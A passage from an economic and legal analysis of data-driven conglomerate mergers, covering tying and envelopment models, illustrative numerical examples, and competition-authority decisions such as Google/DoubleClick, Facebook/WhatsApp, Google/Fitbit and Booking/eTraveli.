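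Later work relaxed some of the conditions for digital products. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) considers a second market with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Tying gives the monopolist's version a head start in users, which makes rivals' versions less attractive, and the monopolist doesn't have to commit in advance. The effect on welfare is ambiguous, since tying can also lead more people to use the first product. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets* (Choi and Jeon) studies services that are often free to users because advertisers pay. A firm can't easily charge less than zero for such a service, and tying is a way around that limit.

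In all these models the monopolist moves into a new market. It can also tie to protect its existing market, if a firm that starts by selling B might later make its own A. Keeping that firm out of B removes a potential challenger in A. This is the entrenchment described in premise 3, and most of the theories about data are versions of it.

### Three cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Procter & Gamble Co* (1967) concerned the 1957 purchase of Clorox by Procter, a soap and detergent maker. Clorox was the leading American producer of household bleach, with 48.8% of national sales. All liquid bleach is chemically identical, so producers competed largely through advertising. Clorox spent about $3.7 million a year on it, while Procter spent more than $80 million and received large volume discounts.

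The Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order to undo the purchase. It expected small producers to compete less vigorously for fear of retaliation and newcomers to be more reluctant to challenge Procter. It also accepted that Procter had been the firm most likely to enter the bleach market on its own. The Court described how Clorox had already fought off one newcomer. Purex, a smaller producer, tested a new bleach in Erie, Pennsylvania, and took a third of sales there in five months. Clorox recovered by cutting its price, adding television advertising and offering a cheap ironing board cover.

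The lower court had noted that other producers were selling "more bleach for more money than ever before" since the merger. The Supreme Court replied that the law is concerned with probabilities and doesn't require proof of anticompetitive conduct. It also held that possible savings were no defence, and it counted Procter's advertising discounts against the merger. A modern economist would ask whether those discounts might have made bleach cheaper.

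In 2001 the European Commission prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had been willing to allow with conditions. General Electric made jet engines and Honeywell made avionics, the electronic systems in aircraft. The Commission expected the merged firm to offer discounts on packages of both, and expected rivals that made only one to lose sales, invest less and eventually drop out. In 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the prohibition, but only because the two firms competed directly in some products, such as engines for corporate jets. It found the Commission hadn't shown that the merged firm was likely to bundle engines with avionics.

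The Commission also prohibited Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel in 2001. Tetra Laval dominated carton packaging for drinks and Sidel made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission expected Tetra to press its carton customers into buying Sidel machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2005. The Court of Justice said the quality of the evidence is especially important in such cases, because the prediction covers years and depends on a chain of cause and effect that is "dimly discernible". It also found that the Commission should have considered Tetra's promises not to bundle.

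The law thus moved from forbidding a merger because of its probable effects to requiring convincing evidence for each link in the causal chain. All three deals also joined businesses much more closely related than those the cross-sector claim must cover. Detergent and bleach, engines and avionics, and cartons and bottling machines were each pairs of products with many of the same customers. The Supreme Court called Procter's purchase a "product-extension merger" and reserved the term "pure conglomerate" for mergers between firms with no economic relationship.

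### The efficiency reply

Mergers between makers of products that people use together can lower prices even when both firms have monopolies. Suppose buyers want engines and avionics only in pairs, both cost nothing to make, and the number of pairs sold is 12 minus their total price. If two firms set their prices separately, each charges 4. The pair costs 8, four pairs are sold and each firm earns 16. A single owner would charge 6 for the pair, sell six and earn 36, more than the two firms' combined 32. Separate firms charge more because each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its price. The French economist Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838.

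Some rivals may lose sales simply because the merged firm's package is a better deal. The authority then has to decide whether customers' gains now outweigh the risk that the rivals leave and prices rise later. A merger of unrelated products brings no such price cut, though the merged firm may still save on overheads or data collection.

Langus and Lipatov (2021), in *Does Envelopment through Data Advantage Call for New Regulation?*, add that firms without market power routinely tie products, presumably because it saves costs or suits customers. They believe digital platforms gain even more from combining services, since this is often how one platform challenges another.

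### Platform envelopment and privacy policies

A platform is a service that connects groups of users, as a card network connects shoppers and shops. Because of network effects and the trouble of switching, a newcomer generally has to offer something revolutionary to displace an established platform. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2010) describes how a firm with a platform in another market can instead bundle its own service with a copy of the established platform's service and sell the bundle to users the two platforms share.

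Envelopment of this kind can break up monopolies. According to Langus and Lipatov, Eisenmann and his co-authors counted 42 cases. The target disappeared in four, the entrant failed in eight, and the two went on competing in the other 30. These results are reassuring, but they do not show what happens when a dominant firm enters a market to keep the firm already there small.

Condorelli and Padilla (2024), in *Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying*, model how a dominant firm can protect its market by entering another one and collecting data there. One firm dominates a primary market where data are valuable, such as online advertising. Another dominates a secondary market where customers generate a lot of data, such as fitness trackers. The tracker firm could enter advertising, but only if it alone had the tracker data. So the advertising firm starts selling trackers below cost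 and makes customers accept a privacy policy that lets it combine their data from all its services, which Condorelli and Padilla call privacy-policy tying. The tracker firm loses its customers, and with them its chance of entering advertising. Compass Lexecon's *Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (2020), an interview with Padilla, describes the practice as bundling user data across "unrelated services", which is close to the claim about cross-sector data aggregation.

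Suppose the advertising firm earns €100 million a year as a monopolist and €40 million if the tracker firm enters. The tracker firm would also earn €40 million from advertising, less €10 million in entry costs. The advertising firm would therefore accept a loss of up to €60 million on cheap trackers to keep its monopoly, while the tracker firm would accept a loss of at most €30 million for the chance to enter. The advertising firm can outbid the tracker firm by losing slightly more than €30 million, which leaves it with almost €70 million. Tracker buyers benefit from the low prices, but advertisers still have only one seller.

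Langus and Lipatov reply that this result depends on conditions that may rarely hold together:

- The tracker firm can enter advertising if, and only if, it has the data to itself.
- The advertising firm moves first and has enough time to win over most tracker customers.
- The tracker firm hasn't already collected enough data to enter.
- Customers use one provider, so only one firm ends up with their data.
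- A monopoly in advertising earns more than two competitors would earn between them.

The last condition can fail if the newcomer offers something different enough. Suppose that after entry the advertising firm would still earn €70 million and the tracker firm €50 million, because they appeal to different advertisers. The advertising firm would then sacrifice only €30 million to stop entry, while the tracker firm would sacrifice up to €40 million to enter. The advertising firm would give up, and the market would have two sellers.

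Langus and Lipatov also doubt that a maker of fitness trackers was ever a serious threat in search advertising, whatever data it had. Other large platforms were much more credible competitors. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the mechanism could still apply where the smaller firm really could enter. An authority would have to look for evidence of that, such as the target's business plans. Both sides of this argument include people at economic consultancies, Padilla at Compass Lexecon and Langus at ECA Economics.

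### Data from one market, personalised prices in another

*Data-Driven Mergers and Personalization* (Chen, Choe and colleagues, 2020) studies a merger between a firm that collects data in one market and a firm that can use them in another. Two firms compete in each market. In the data-collecting market, such as fitness trackers, a customer's purchase reveals their tastes. The merged firm can then offer that customer a tailored product at a personalized price in the data-using market, such as digital health care.

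Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a firm at each end, and people prefer the product nearer to their taste. Prices are margins over cost, scaled so that the margin in the data-using market before the merger is 1. Customers who buy both products from the merged firm get an extra benefit, ω, for instance because the tracker works smoothly with the health service. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for three values of ω.

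| Extra benefit from buying both (ω) | Merged firm's price in the data-collecting market (1.50 before) | Its share of that market (37.5% before) | Its personal prices in the data-using market (1.00 before) | Customers of the data-using market as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 55% | 2.09 to 2.64 | Better off |
| 1.8 | −0.84 | 96% | 2.76 to 3.72 | Worse off |
| 2.5 | −1.00 | 100% | 3.50 to 4.50 | Worse off |

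A negative price means the merged firm sells trackers below cost, which it does because it can charge each extra tracker customer a personalized price for health care. Health care customers get a better product, so the higher prices don't harm all of them. At ω = 1, the losers are the 32% whose tastes fit the merged firm's product best, because the firm now knows they would have bought from it anyway. The others gain, partly because the rival has cut its price.

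Customers of the data-using market lose as a group once ω exceeds about 1.62, and when it reaches 2 the merged firm takes over both markets. Customers of the data-collecting market gain at first because trackers are cheap. If the rivals leave, customers in both markets are worse off than before the merger. Chen and colleagues conclude that low prices are poor evidence that such a merger is efficient. If the merged firm has to share its data with its rival in the data-using market, ω must reach 5 before it takes over.

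An ω of 2 means customers value the convenience of buying both products from one firm at twice the normal profit margin on the health service. That might be true of a watch and a health app designed to work together, but it is hard to imagine for a payment card and a clinic, let alone a clinic and a haulage firm. The model also assumes that someone's taste in one market reveals their taste in the other. In an extension where this is true of only half the customers, the threshold for taking over both markets is 11 by the formula.

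Chen and colleagues also note that if ω were zero, the two firms could reach the same result by trading the data under a contract. In their model, a merger differs from a data trade because the products work better together.

### Whether the firms could trade the data without merging

de Cornière and Taylor (2023), in *Data-Driven Mergers*, make the possibility of trade their central question. Their products neither compete with nor complement one another, so their model is a better match for unrelated sectors. One firm has a monopoly in market A and collects data as a by-product. Two firms compete in market B and could use those data.

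Suppose the data make products in market B better, and that 2 − p million people buy product A at a price of p euros. It costs nothing to supply. Suppose also that data from each million of them make a B firm's product worth €1 more to each of its potential customers. In the simplest version of the model, the price of A is then:

| Situation | Price of A | Customers of A whose data someone can use in market B |
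|---|---|---|
| No merger, and trade in data is impossible | €1.00 | None |
| Merger | €0.76 | 1.24 million |
| No merger, and firms can trade data | €0.67 | 1.33 million |

If the firms can't trade data, the merger gives the owner of A a reason to cut its price and attract more customers, because their data are now useful to its sister company. Customers in both markets gain. If the firms can trade data, an independent owner of A sells its data exclusively to the higher bidder in market B. Each bidder pays partly to use the data and partly to keep them from a competitor. Because of the bidders' second motive, the independent owner collects even more data than a merged firm would, so a merger raises the price of A and leaves customers in both markets worse off.

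The results change if firms in market B use the data to get more money out of their customers, for example through more intrusive targeted advertising. The merger then helps customers in market A and harms those in market B, whether or not the firms could have traded the data.

These harms can occur without any firm leaving a market or staying out of one, whereas in Condorelli and Padilla's model the harm comes from keeping a challenger out. But the harm from a merger that ends trade in data arises only if the owner of A has market power as a seller of data, earns enough from selling data to affect how it treats its own customers, and gets more data by treating them better.

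For the invented group, the merger's benefit depends on why the payments firm and the clinics couldn't have traded their data. If neither side would trust a contract, the merger may benefit customers by removing that obstacle. But a merger that gets around privacy law deserves much less credit, as de Cornière and Taylor point out, and privacy law is the more likely obstacle for medical files.

### Deterring entry with economies of scope

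Guijarro, Vidal and Pla's *Entry deterrence by exploiting economies of scope in data aggregation* (2025, revised April 2026) models market entry when datasets are complementary. An incumbent and a challenger each buy data to train a machine-learning system and use its predictions to provide a service. The challenger must also pay a fixed cost, F, to enter. One supplier sells to both firms and another sells only to the incumbent, so only the incumbent can combine the two kinds of data. The model assumes that the combination is worth more than the sum of its parts.

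The game has three steps:

1. The incumbent decides how much exclusive data to buy.
2. The challenger sees this and decides whether to enter.
3. If it enters, both firms choose how much to buy from the shared supplier. If not, the incumbent is that supplier's only customer.

The shared supplier's costs rise as it produces more, so the price per unit is

w = 2c(d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts the incumbent and the challenger buy, and c measures how costly the data are to produce. The challenger's profit is

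η(d₂) − w·d₂ − F,

where η(d₂) is the value of predictions based on d₂ units of data. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.

Exclusive data give the incumbent an indirect advantage. Because the datasets are complementary, each unit of shared data is worth more to the incumbent once it has the exclusive data, so it buys more. This raises w, the price the challenger has to pay for shared data. If the challenger can no longer cover F, it stays out.

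With the formulas as printed, the challenger would always enter, because it would take in 0.05 without buying any data, about 70 times the highest entry cost in the paper. The simulations presumably leave out this starting value. If so, under the paper's standard settings, a challenger can earn about 0.0013 before the entry cost when it expects the incumbent to buy 0.05 units of shared data, but only about 0.0003 when it expects the incumbent to buy 0.08 units. At the middle of the paper's three entry costs, 0.0005, the challenger would enter in the first case and stay out in the second.

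The simulations vary the cost of producing the exclusive data and the cost of entry:

| Cost of the exclusive data | Low entry cost | Medium entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Blockaded | Blockaded |
| 0.67 | Deterred | Blockaded |
| 0.83 | Accommodated | Deterred |
| 1.00 | Accommodated | Deterred |

Entry is "blockaded" when the exclusive data the incumbent would buy anyway is enough to keep the challenger out. It is "deterred" when the incumbent buys more to keep the challenger out, and "accommodated" when the incumbent lets the challenger in because keeping it out would cost too much. Stronger economies of scope have much the same effect as cheaper exclusive data.

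Total welfare in the model is higher when the incumbent keeps the challenger out than when it lets the challenger in. This total covers only the four firms, because the model has no customers. Guijarro and colleagues say that including customers would reverse the result, since a monopoly would serve them worse than two competing services. They suggest that regulators could help challengers by making exclusive data more expensive to produce.

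The results are simulations for a few settings, not general proofs. Guijarro and colleagues support the assumption that the combination is worth more than its parts by citing the Dutch health study and the search engine study by Schäfer and Sapi, but neither study combined data from unrelated businesses. The results also depend on the shared supplier selling each unit of data only once. A supplier can usually sell the same records to both firms, and the incumbent's purchases would then do much less to raise the challenger's price.

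### The invented group as the incumbent

Suppose the payments firm sells insurers a service that predicts which customers will need expensive treatment, and a challenger wants to offer a similar one. Both can buy shopping records from a supermarket chain. The chain has to recruit more people into its loyalty scheme to supply more records, so its price per record rises by 20 cents for every 100,000 records sold. Each record is worth €1.20 to either firm. Entry costs the challenger €50,000 a year.

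Without the clinics, each firm buys 200,000 records at €0.80. The challenger earns 40 cents on each, or €80,000, and it enters.

Now the group buys the clinics, and the medical files make each shopping record worth €1.80 to the payments firm. If the challenger entered, the payments firm would buy 400,000 records and the challenger 100,000, at €1.00 each. The challenger would earn €20,000, less than its entry cost, so it stays out. The payments firm then buys 450,000 records at €0.90, and insurers have only one supplier. The supermarket chain also loses, because it sells fewer records at a lower price than if both firms were buying.

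This conglomerate effect arises without tying or below-cost sales, but it depends on the clinic files raising the value of a shopping record by half. In the Dutch health study, doubling the number of columns improved accuracy by about 6% to 10%. If a record's value rose by 10%, to €1.32, the challenger would still enter, buying 180,000 records at €0.84 and earning about €65,000. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to an insurer. Entry would also be easier if the chain sold the same records to both firms.

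### From product markets to AI capability

All of these models predict power over particular customers, such as tracker buyers, patients, advertisers or insurers, but not which firm will have the most capable AI.

Guijarro and colleagues come closest, because their firms buy data to train a machine-learning system. But they assume how much the system improves with more data, and they study whether a challenger enters. Chen and colleagues separate the number of customers whose data a firm has from the quality of its data analytics, meaning how well it can turn those data into a tailored product. Analytics is a reasonable stand-in for AI capability, but in their main model the merger leaves it unchanged. They report that their qualitative results hold when analytics improves with the amount of data. In an earlier paper, de Cornière and Taylor (2020) list training algorithms among the uses of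 data, alongside targeting advertisements and setting personal prices, but they study how data affect competition between firms.

A firm could therefore use ordinary AI to gain power in the ways these models describe. The payments firm in the example needs only a decent prediction model and exclusive access to medical files.

Guijarro and colleagues' mechanism could still apply to general models if developers competed for an input that only one buyer can use at a time and whose price rises with demand. The time of specialists who write and check training tasks fits this description better than web text or most licensed archives, which any number of developers can use at once. If a developer's own data made specialists' work more valuable to it, it would hire more of them, and its rivals would have to pay more for the rest.

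## What merger authorities decided about combined datasets

The models of data-driven mergers do not explain how an authority would recognise a harmful one. Since 2007, authorities in Europe, the United States and Australia have reviewed several purchases that would put two large stores of personal data under one owner. They usually asked whether the added data would give the buyer an advantage in advertising that rivals could not match, and usually concluded that it would not.

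### Google and DoubleClick

In April 2007, Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, whose software delivered and measured banner advertisements on other companies' websites. Google had records of what people searched for, and DoubleClick's software recorded which advertisements people saw on many sites, and so which pages they visited. Competitors feared that a company with both sets of records could target advertisements better than anyone else.

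The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the Google/DoubleClick merger for almost eight months. According to the *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* (2007), its staff conducted more than 100 interviews and reviewed over 2 million pages of documents. The commissioners voted 4–1 to close the case. They said the records belonged to DoubleClick's customers, so Google could not simply take them, a conclusion Google (2007) welcomed on its blog. They added that Microsoft and Yahoo had valuable data of their own, and that the competitors' complaint amounted to a fear that Google would offer a better product. The FTC also said it had no legal power to block a merger over privacy.

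Pamela Jones Harbour was the only dissenter. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) pointed out that merger law is meant to look ahead. She suggested that the agency could have defined a market for the data themselves, meaning data useful for targeting people by their behaviour. She concluded that the merger might bring some efficiencies but had more potential to harm competition, a passage quoted in Search Engine Land's *FTC’s Xmas Gift To Google*.

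The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions in March 2008. It reasoned that Microsoft and Yahoo could already combine search records with browsing records. Out-Law reported at the time that the Commission also thought Google would have no incentive to shut rivals out of ad serving, because doing so was unlikely to be profitable. The committee of national authorities that advises the Commission had agreed in the European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2008).

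In 2016, Google changed its privacy policy so that it could combine DoubleClick's browsing records with the personal information in people's Google accounts. It did not need permission from a merger authority, because neither authority that reviewed the DoubleClick acquisition had attached a condition about data.

The prediction about incentives was less accurate. In September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom* reports that the Commission found abuse between 2014 and 2025, and put Google's share of the market for publishers' ad servers at 91%. Google held that share through DoubleClick for Publishers, the successor to the product it had bought. Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google’s ad tech monopoly* reports that the Commission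 found Google used this ad server to favour its own advertising exchange over rivals.

That is close to the foreclosure the Commission had thought unprofitable in 2008. But Google did this by controlling several linked tools, not by knowing more about users, so the episode is better evidence for ordinary leverage than for the data theory. It also can't show what Google would have built without DoubleClick. Bergqvist, who examines why neither authority opposed the deal, counts 256 companies that Google has acquired since 1998, most of them with little attention.

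### Facebook, WhatsApp and the matching of accounts

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp had so little revenue that the deal fell below the European Commission's thresholds for review. As Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains, three national authorities would each have examined the deal, so Facebook asked the Commission for a single review.

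Facebook had detailed profiles of its users, while WhatsApp had phone numbers and some information about how people used the service. The European Commission (2014) considered whether Facebook could use WhatsApp's data to improve its targeted advertising. It concluded that advertisers would still have enough other suppliers, and that a large amount of valuable user data lay outside Facebook's exclusive control. The Commission cleared Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp on 3 October 2014, five weeks after receiving the notification.

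Inge Graef argued on an LSE blog that the Commission had assessed the possible harm from data concentration too narrowly, by considering only online advertising. Data can also help a service attract and keep users, and services can compete by offering better privacy.

To combine the two datasets, Facebook had to work out which WhatsApp account belonged to which Facebook account. It told the European Commission in 2014 that it couldn't do this reliably and automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission investigated and found that the technical means to match accounts had existed in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known about them. Facebook acknowledged that it had negligently given incorrect or misleading information.

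The European Commission (2017) fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.6% of the announced price of WhatsApp, for giving misleading information during its review of the merger. It was the first such fine under the 2004 merger rules. The clearance stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook combined its data with WhatsApp's, and had found that enough data was available from rivals. The case shows how much an authority depends on companies for facts about what they can do with their own databases.

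The US FTC made a different argument when it sued in 2020 to undo the WhatsApp purchase, claiming that Facebook had bought a potential rival. A federal judge ruled against the agency in November 2025.

### LinkedIn and Shazam

Microsoft's $26.2 billion purchase of the professional network LinkedIn in 2016 was an early merger case involving training data. Salesforce, the leading seller of software for managing sales and customer relationships, had also wanted to buy LinkedIn. It objected that Microsoft, which sold similar software, could keep LinkedIn's database from competitors. The Commission examined whether rivals needed the full database to develop advanced features, including through machine learning, and decided that they could compete without it.

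The Commission also considered how combining the two companies' data would affect advertising. It assumed for this purpose that data protection law would allow the combination, and found that plenty of comparable data would remain available to others. The conditions it attached for five years addressed the risk that Microsoft would use Windows and Office to favour LinkedIn over other professional networks, and none restricted how Microsoft could use LinkedIn's data.

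Salesforce has kept its lead in the market, so the Commission seems to have been right that rivals could do without LinkedIn's database. But the value of the database has changed. In November 2025, LinkedIn began training generative AI models on data from European members who do not opt out. The Commission had considered machine learning only as a way to improve sales software.

Apple's 2018 purchase of the song-recognition app Shazam involved a different use of data. Shazam had access to data on which songs people looked up and, on some phones, which other music apps they had installed. Under the theory of harm described by Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues, Apple might use data on streaming customers' preferences to limit rivals' ability to compete, for example by offering Apple Music to people it knew were using Spotify.

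The European Commission reviewed Apple's purchase of Shazam at the request of seven European countries. It compared Shazam's data with other datasets by variety, volume, value and velocity (the speed of collecting new data). It found that Shazam's data were not unique and would not let Apple shut out its rivals, and it cleared the deal unconditionally. Spotify has remained the largest music subscription service, which fits that prediction, though outsiders cannot observe how much Apple has used the data.

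### Why the Commission objected to Google and Fitbit

Google agreed to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers and smartwatches, for $2.1 billion in 2019. This time the European Commission concluded that joining the datasets would itself harm competition (*Case M.9660*, 2020).

Fitbit collected data from sensors in its devices and from what users typed into its app, and it drew inferences from both. The Commission was not concerned about any market in which Google and Fitbit competed. It nevertheless treated the data concern as a horizontal one, under a rule about mergers that give a firm so much control over an asset, in this case health and fitness data, that rivals find it harder to enter or expand.

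Google was already dominant in search advertising, with more than 90% of every national market for which the Commission could calculate shares. The Commission sent questionnaires to advertising companies, media agencies and competitors. Every respondent that gave an informative answer thought Fitbit's data would materially improve Google's ability to target advertisements. One gave the example of a seller of €500 triathlon suits bidding to reach only people whose trackers showed they were triathletes. Another suggested that advertisers could target people whose heart rates indicated a cardiac risk.

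Google replied that Fitbit had few users compared with Google's own services, and that better targeting could affect advertisements worth at most 0.5% of its search advertising revenue. It called the Commission's theory an "efficiency offence", because the supposed harm was that Google's product would improve. It also said the Commission should have to measure the improvement and prove that the harm outweighed it.

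The Commission did not quantify the gain. It accepted that targeting might improve at first, but expected weaker competition to lead to higher prices and less innovation later. It gave little weight to Google's public promise not to use the data for advertising, because the promise was not legally binding. Respondents had pointed out that Google's earlier statements about its purchase of the AI company DeepMind had not matched its later behaviour.

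This evidence is weaker than the confident conclusion suggests. Many respondents were Google's competitors or customers, who had an interest in the outcome, and they gave opinions about usefulness. Nobody in the Fitbit case appears to have measured the gain from extra columns, as the Dutch health study did. However, an authority has to decide before the companies combine their data, when only the companies themselves could run such a test.

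The Commission reached different conclusions about other uses of the same data. For general search, it thought Fitbit's data would add little because records of what people type and click mattered far more than heart rates. For digital health care, it found that other makers of wearable devices collected similar amounts and kinds of data. It also pointed to new entrants such as Amazon, which launched its Halo wristband in August 2020 and shut it down in 2023.

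The European Commission did see a danger for health companies that already relied on Fitbit. They obtained users' data, with their permission, through Fitbit's web interface for other companies' software, which Google might close to favour its own health services. A third concern was that Google might make rival watches work less well with Android phones. Fifteen member states' representatives agreed with the concerns about advertising and health data, according to the European Commission (2020).

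### The data silo and the other promises

Google's remedy was to keep Fitbit's data in a separate store, or silo, that its advertising systems could not access. The Commission approved of the idea but rejected two versions before accepting a third.

| | First offer | Second offer | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years, and the Commission can add up to 10 more |
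| Data typed in by users | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Smart scales and clip-on trackers | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Outside monitor | Appoints "a technical expert" | Must have relevant technical experience and audit a set list of items | Can also inspect the technical means of separation |
| Users' choice about other Google services | Not included | Not included | Users can grant or refuse use of their data |

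The details of the offer mattered because Google earns most of its money from advertising and runs many connected services. The first offer might have let Google use Fitbit data for advertisements in Maps or the Chrome browser. The final version covers all online advertising on Google's services. It also stops Google from sending Fitbit's data to another company and getting it back to use in advertising. It protects only users in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

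Some respondents wanted the silo to include payment and account data. The Commission refused because Google already had such data on millions of people and Fitbit's would add little. It considered only the health and fitness data a significant addition.

Google promised health companies ten years of free access to the data Fitbit already shared, as long as users consent. The Commission worried that the list of shared data types would become outdated, so the final version has a rule for adding to it. If at least three of the five largest other makers of wearables give developers a type of data for free, such as skin temperature readings, Google must do the same within about a year, provided its own devices or apps supply that data to users. In October 2020, the five were Apple, Xiaomi, Huawei, Samsung and Garmin.

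This rule gives outsiders roughly the access they would have had if Fitbit had stayed independent, though not everything Google can see. The Commission rejected a proposal for equal access because Fitbit had never shared all its data and the merger should not leave other companies better off than before. A separate ten-year promise requires Google to let rival watches connect to Android phones on the same terms as its own.

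### Critics and the Australian refusal

Fortune (2020) reported that the European consumer group BEUC saw the approval as proof that EU merger control could not stop companies like Google from expanding their market power. Privacy International said the approval would strengthen Google's ability to exploit people's data.

Before the decision, a group of economists objected in a paper titled *Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers*. The group included Chen and Choe, who had co-written the model of trackers and personalised health care prices, so its worry was broader than advertising. In a footnote, the Commission addressed similar concerns that people don't know how companies use their data and that Google's popularity would make it easier to obtain consent. It replied that data protection law already requires companies to inform people and handle their data lawfully.

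That reply covers unlawful use, but a firm can harm customers with data it obtained lawfully, as the merged firm does in Chen and colleagues' model. The silo doesn't prevent this either, since it only blocks the data's use in advertising. The European Commission (2020) considered some of the objections to be outside merger control and better suited to other regulatory tools.

Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit* argues that the Commission missed a chance to assess the merger's effect on the whole ecosystem, meaning the set of linked products that keep customers with one company. A 2019 report for the Commission had recommended this approach for large platforms' purchases of much smaller companies. The article considers Fitbit an ideal test because the deal involved phones, watches, apps, advertising and health care.

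Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, rejected a similar remedy in December 2020, a few days after the Commission had accepted its version. According to the ACCC's *Consultation begins on proposed Google Fitbit undertaking*, Google had offered it a court-enforceable promise, also for ten years and also extendable by up to ten. The ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, said he was not satisfied that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce a long-term promise about behaviour in Australia in such a complex and fast-changing industry. He feared that Google would become the gatekeeper for data from wearables, as it was for data from Android phones.

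Google completed the purchase in January 2021, before the Australian and American authorities had finished their reviews. Australian law at the time did not require companies to wait for approval. The two regulators had considered nearly the same promises but disagreed about whether anyone outside the company could check them.

### How anyone checks

On 13 January 2021, the European Commission approved the London branch of the bank ING as the trustee monitoring Google's commitments, according to the Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021). Google has to keep records of which employees and services may use the protected data, why they have access, and where the data might be stored temporarily. The trustee audits these records, can examine the technical means Google uses to produce them, and reports to the Commission. App developers and makers of rival watches can use a fast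 procedure to bring disputes about access. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* describes this as the first data silo the Commission had accepted in a merger.

The people whose data are in the silo can't check whether the advertising promise is being kept. The trustee's reports are not public, and a user who sees an advertisement for running shoes can't tell whether it was based on tracker data, a search or a guess. App developers notice when their access stops, so they can help enforce the access promises, but the advertising promise depends almost entirely on the trustee.

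Google has since moved Fitbit further into its own systems. According to heise online's *Google postpones Google account requirement for Fitbit users again*, existing users had until early 2025 to switch to a Google account, and Google later extended the deadline to February 2026, then to 19 May 2026. Android Authority (2026) reported that anyone who declined would lose the use of Fitbit and, later, their old data. The silo also covers data in Google accounts, but once everyone has moved, the separation will rely only on access rules inside Google's systems and no longer on separate accounts.

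The advertising promise runs until early 2031. The Commission has to decide in the promise's last year whether to extend it, and by then Google will have had a decade to develop other uses for the data.

### Booking's ecosystem and Amazon's vacuum cleaners

The Commission did use an ecosystem theory in September 2023, when it prohibited Booking's €1.63 billion purchase of the Swedish company eTraveli. Booking had more than 60% of the European market for online travel agencies that sell hotel rooms, while eTraveli sold flights. People often book a flight before looking for a hotel, so the Commission expected the purchase to bring Booking more visitors, many of whom would also book rooms there. It expected this to strengthen Booking's position in hotels and make it harder for rivals to attract customers. The UK authority had cleared the same deal a year earlier.

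The purchase would have combined records of people's flights with records of their hotel stays, but the Commission based its case on the flow of customers and their habit of staying with one site. Booking offered to show flight customers hotel offers from competitors. The Commission rejected this partly because a Booking subsidiary would choose and rank the offers with an algorithm that outsiders could not easily check. The Australian regulator had much the same worry about Fitbit. Booking asked the EU's General Court to annul the prohibition.

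This decision comes closer to premise 3 than the others do, because it prohibited a merger on the ground that a second product would entrench dominance in a first. But flights and hotels are closely related purchases for the same traveller. The reasoning would apply to the invented group only if many people chose its payments service because they had visited its clinics.

Amazon's planned purchase of iRobot, whose Roomba robot vacuums can map the inside of people's homes, raised much public concern about data. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues report that the FTC investigated whether this information would give Amazon an unfair advantage in online retail. When the European Commission opened its in-depth investigation in July 2023, it listed iRobot's user data among its concerns.

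The Commission had changed its focus by November 2023, when it sent Amazon its formal objections. It argued that Amazon could harm rival makers of robot vacuum cleaners by removing their products from its online shop, showing them less prominently or raising the cost of advertising there. These objections would have applied even if Roombas had collected no data. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024, so no authority issued a final decision on the home maps. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan to hand the company to its Chinese manufacturer.

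### The questions that decided the cases

In the five cases where authorities weighed combined data and reached a decision, their answers were mostly about rivals' access to similar data.

| Deal | Data the buyer would add | Could rivals match it, in the authorities' view? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google/DoubleClick | Browsing records | Yes | Cleared |
| Facebook/WhatsApp | Phone numbers and use of a messaging service | Yes | Cleared |
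| Microsoft/LinkedIn | Professional profiles | Yes in advertising, and sales software could do without it | Cleared, with conditions on other matters |
| Apple/Shazam | Songs looked up and music apps installed | Yes | Cleared |
| Google/Fitbit | Health and fitness data | Yes in health care, no in advertising | Cleared, with the data kept out of advertising |

The effect of a combined dataset on competition depends less on its uniqueness than on whether the firms that need such data can get something similar. When Google bought Fitbit, the Commission was reassured about health care because Apple, Samsung and Garmin had similar health data. It reached a different conclusion about advertising because those companies did not make their data available for that use, so Google's advertising rivals could not get similar data quickly or cheaply.

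Google's size also mattered. The Commission had found that Microsoft and LinkedIn were small in advertising, so the same amount of extra data was less worrying there than at a firm with over 90% of search advertising. But Google was already strong in search advertising when it bought DoubleClick, so the stricter result in 2020 must also reflect a change in the Commission's thinking.

Authorities have become more cautious about relying on legal limits on combining data. In 2007, the FTC took reassurance from the limits in DoubleClick's contracts with its customers. Later, in the LinkedIn case, the European Commission assumed that the companies could lawfully combine their data and assessed the effects. It did the same for Fitbit, adding that privacy rules reduce the risk to competition but don't eliminate it. I think this is right, because people can consent to a combination that also harms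 rivals.

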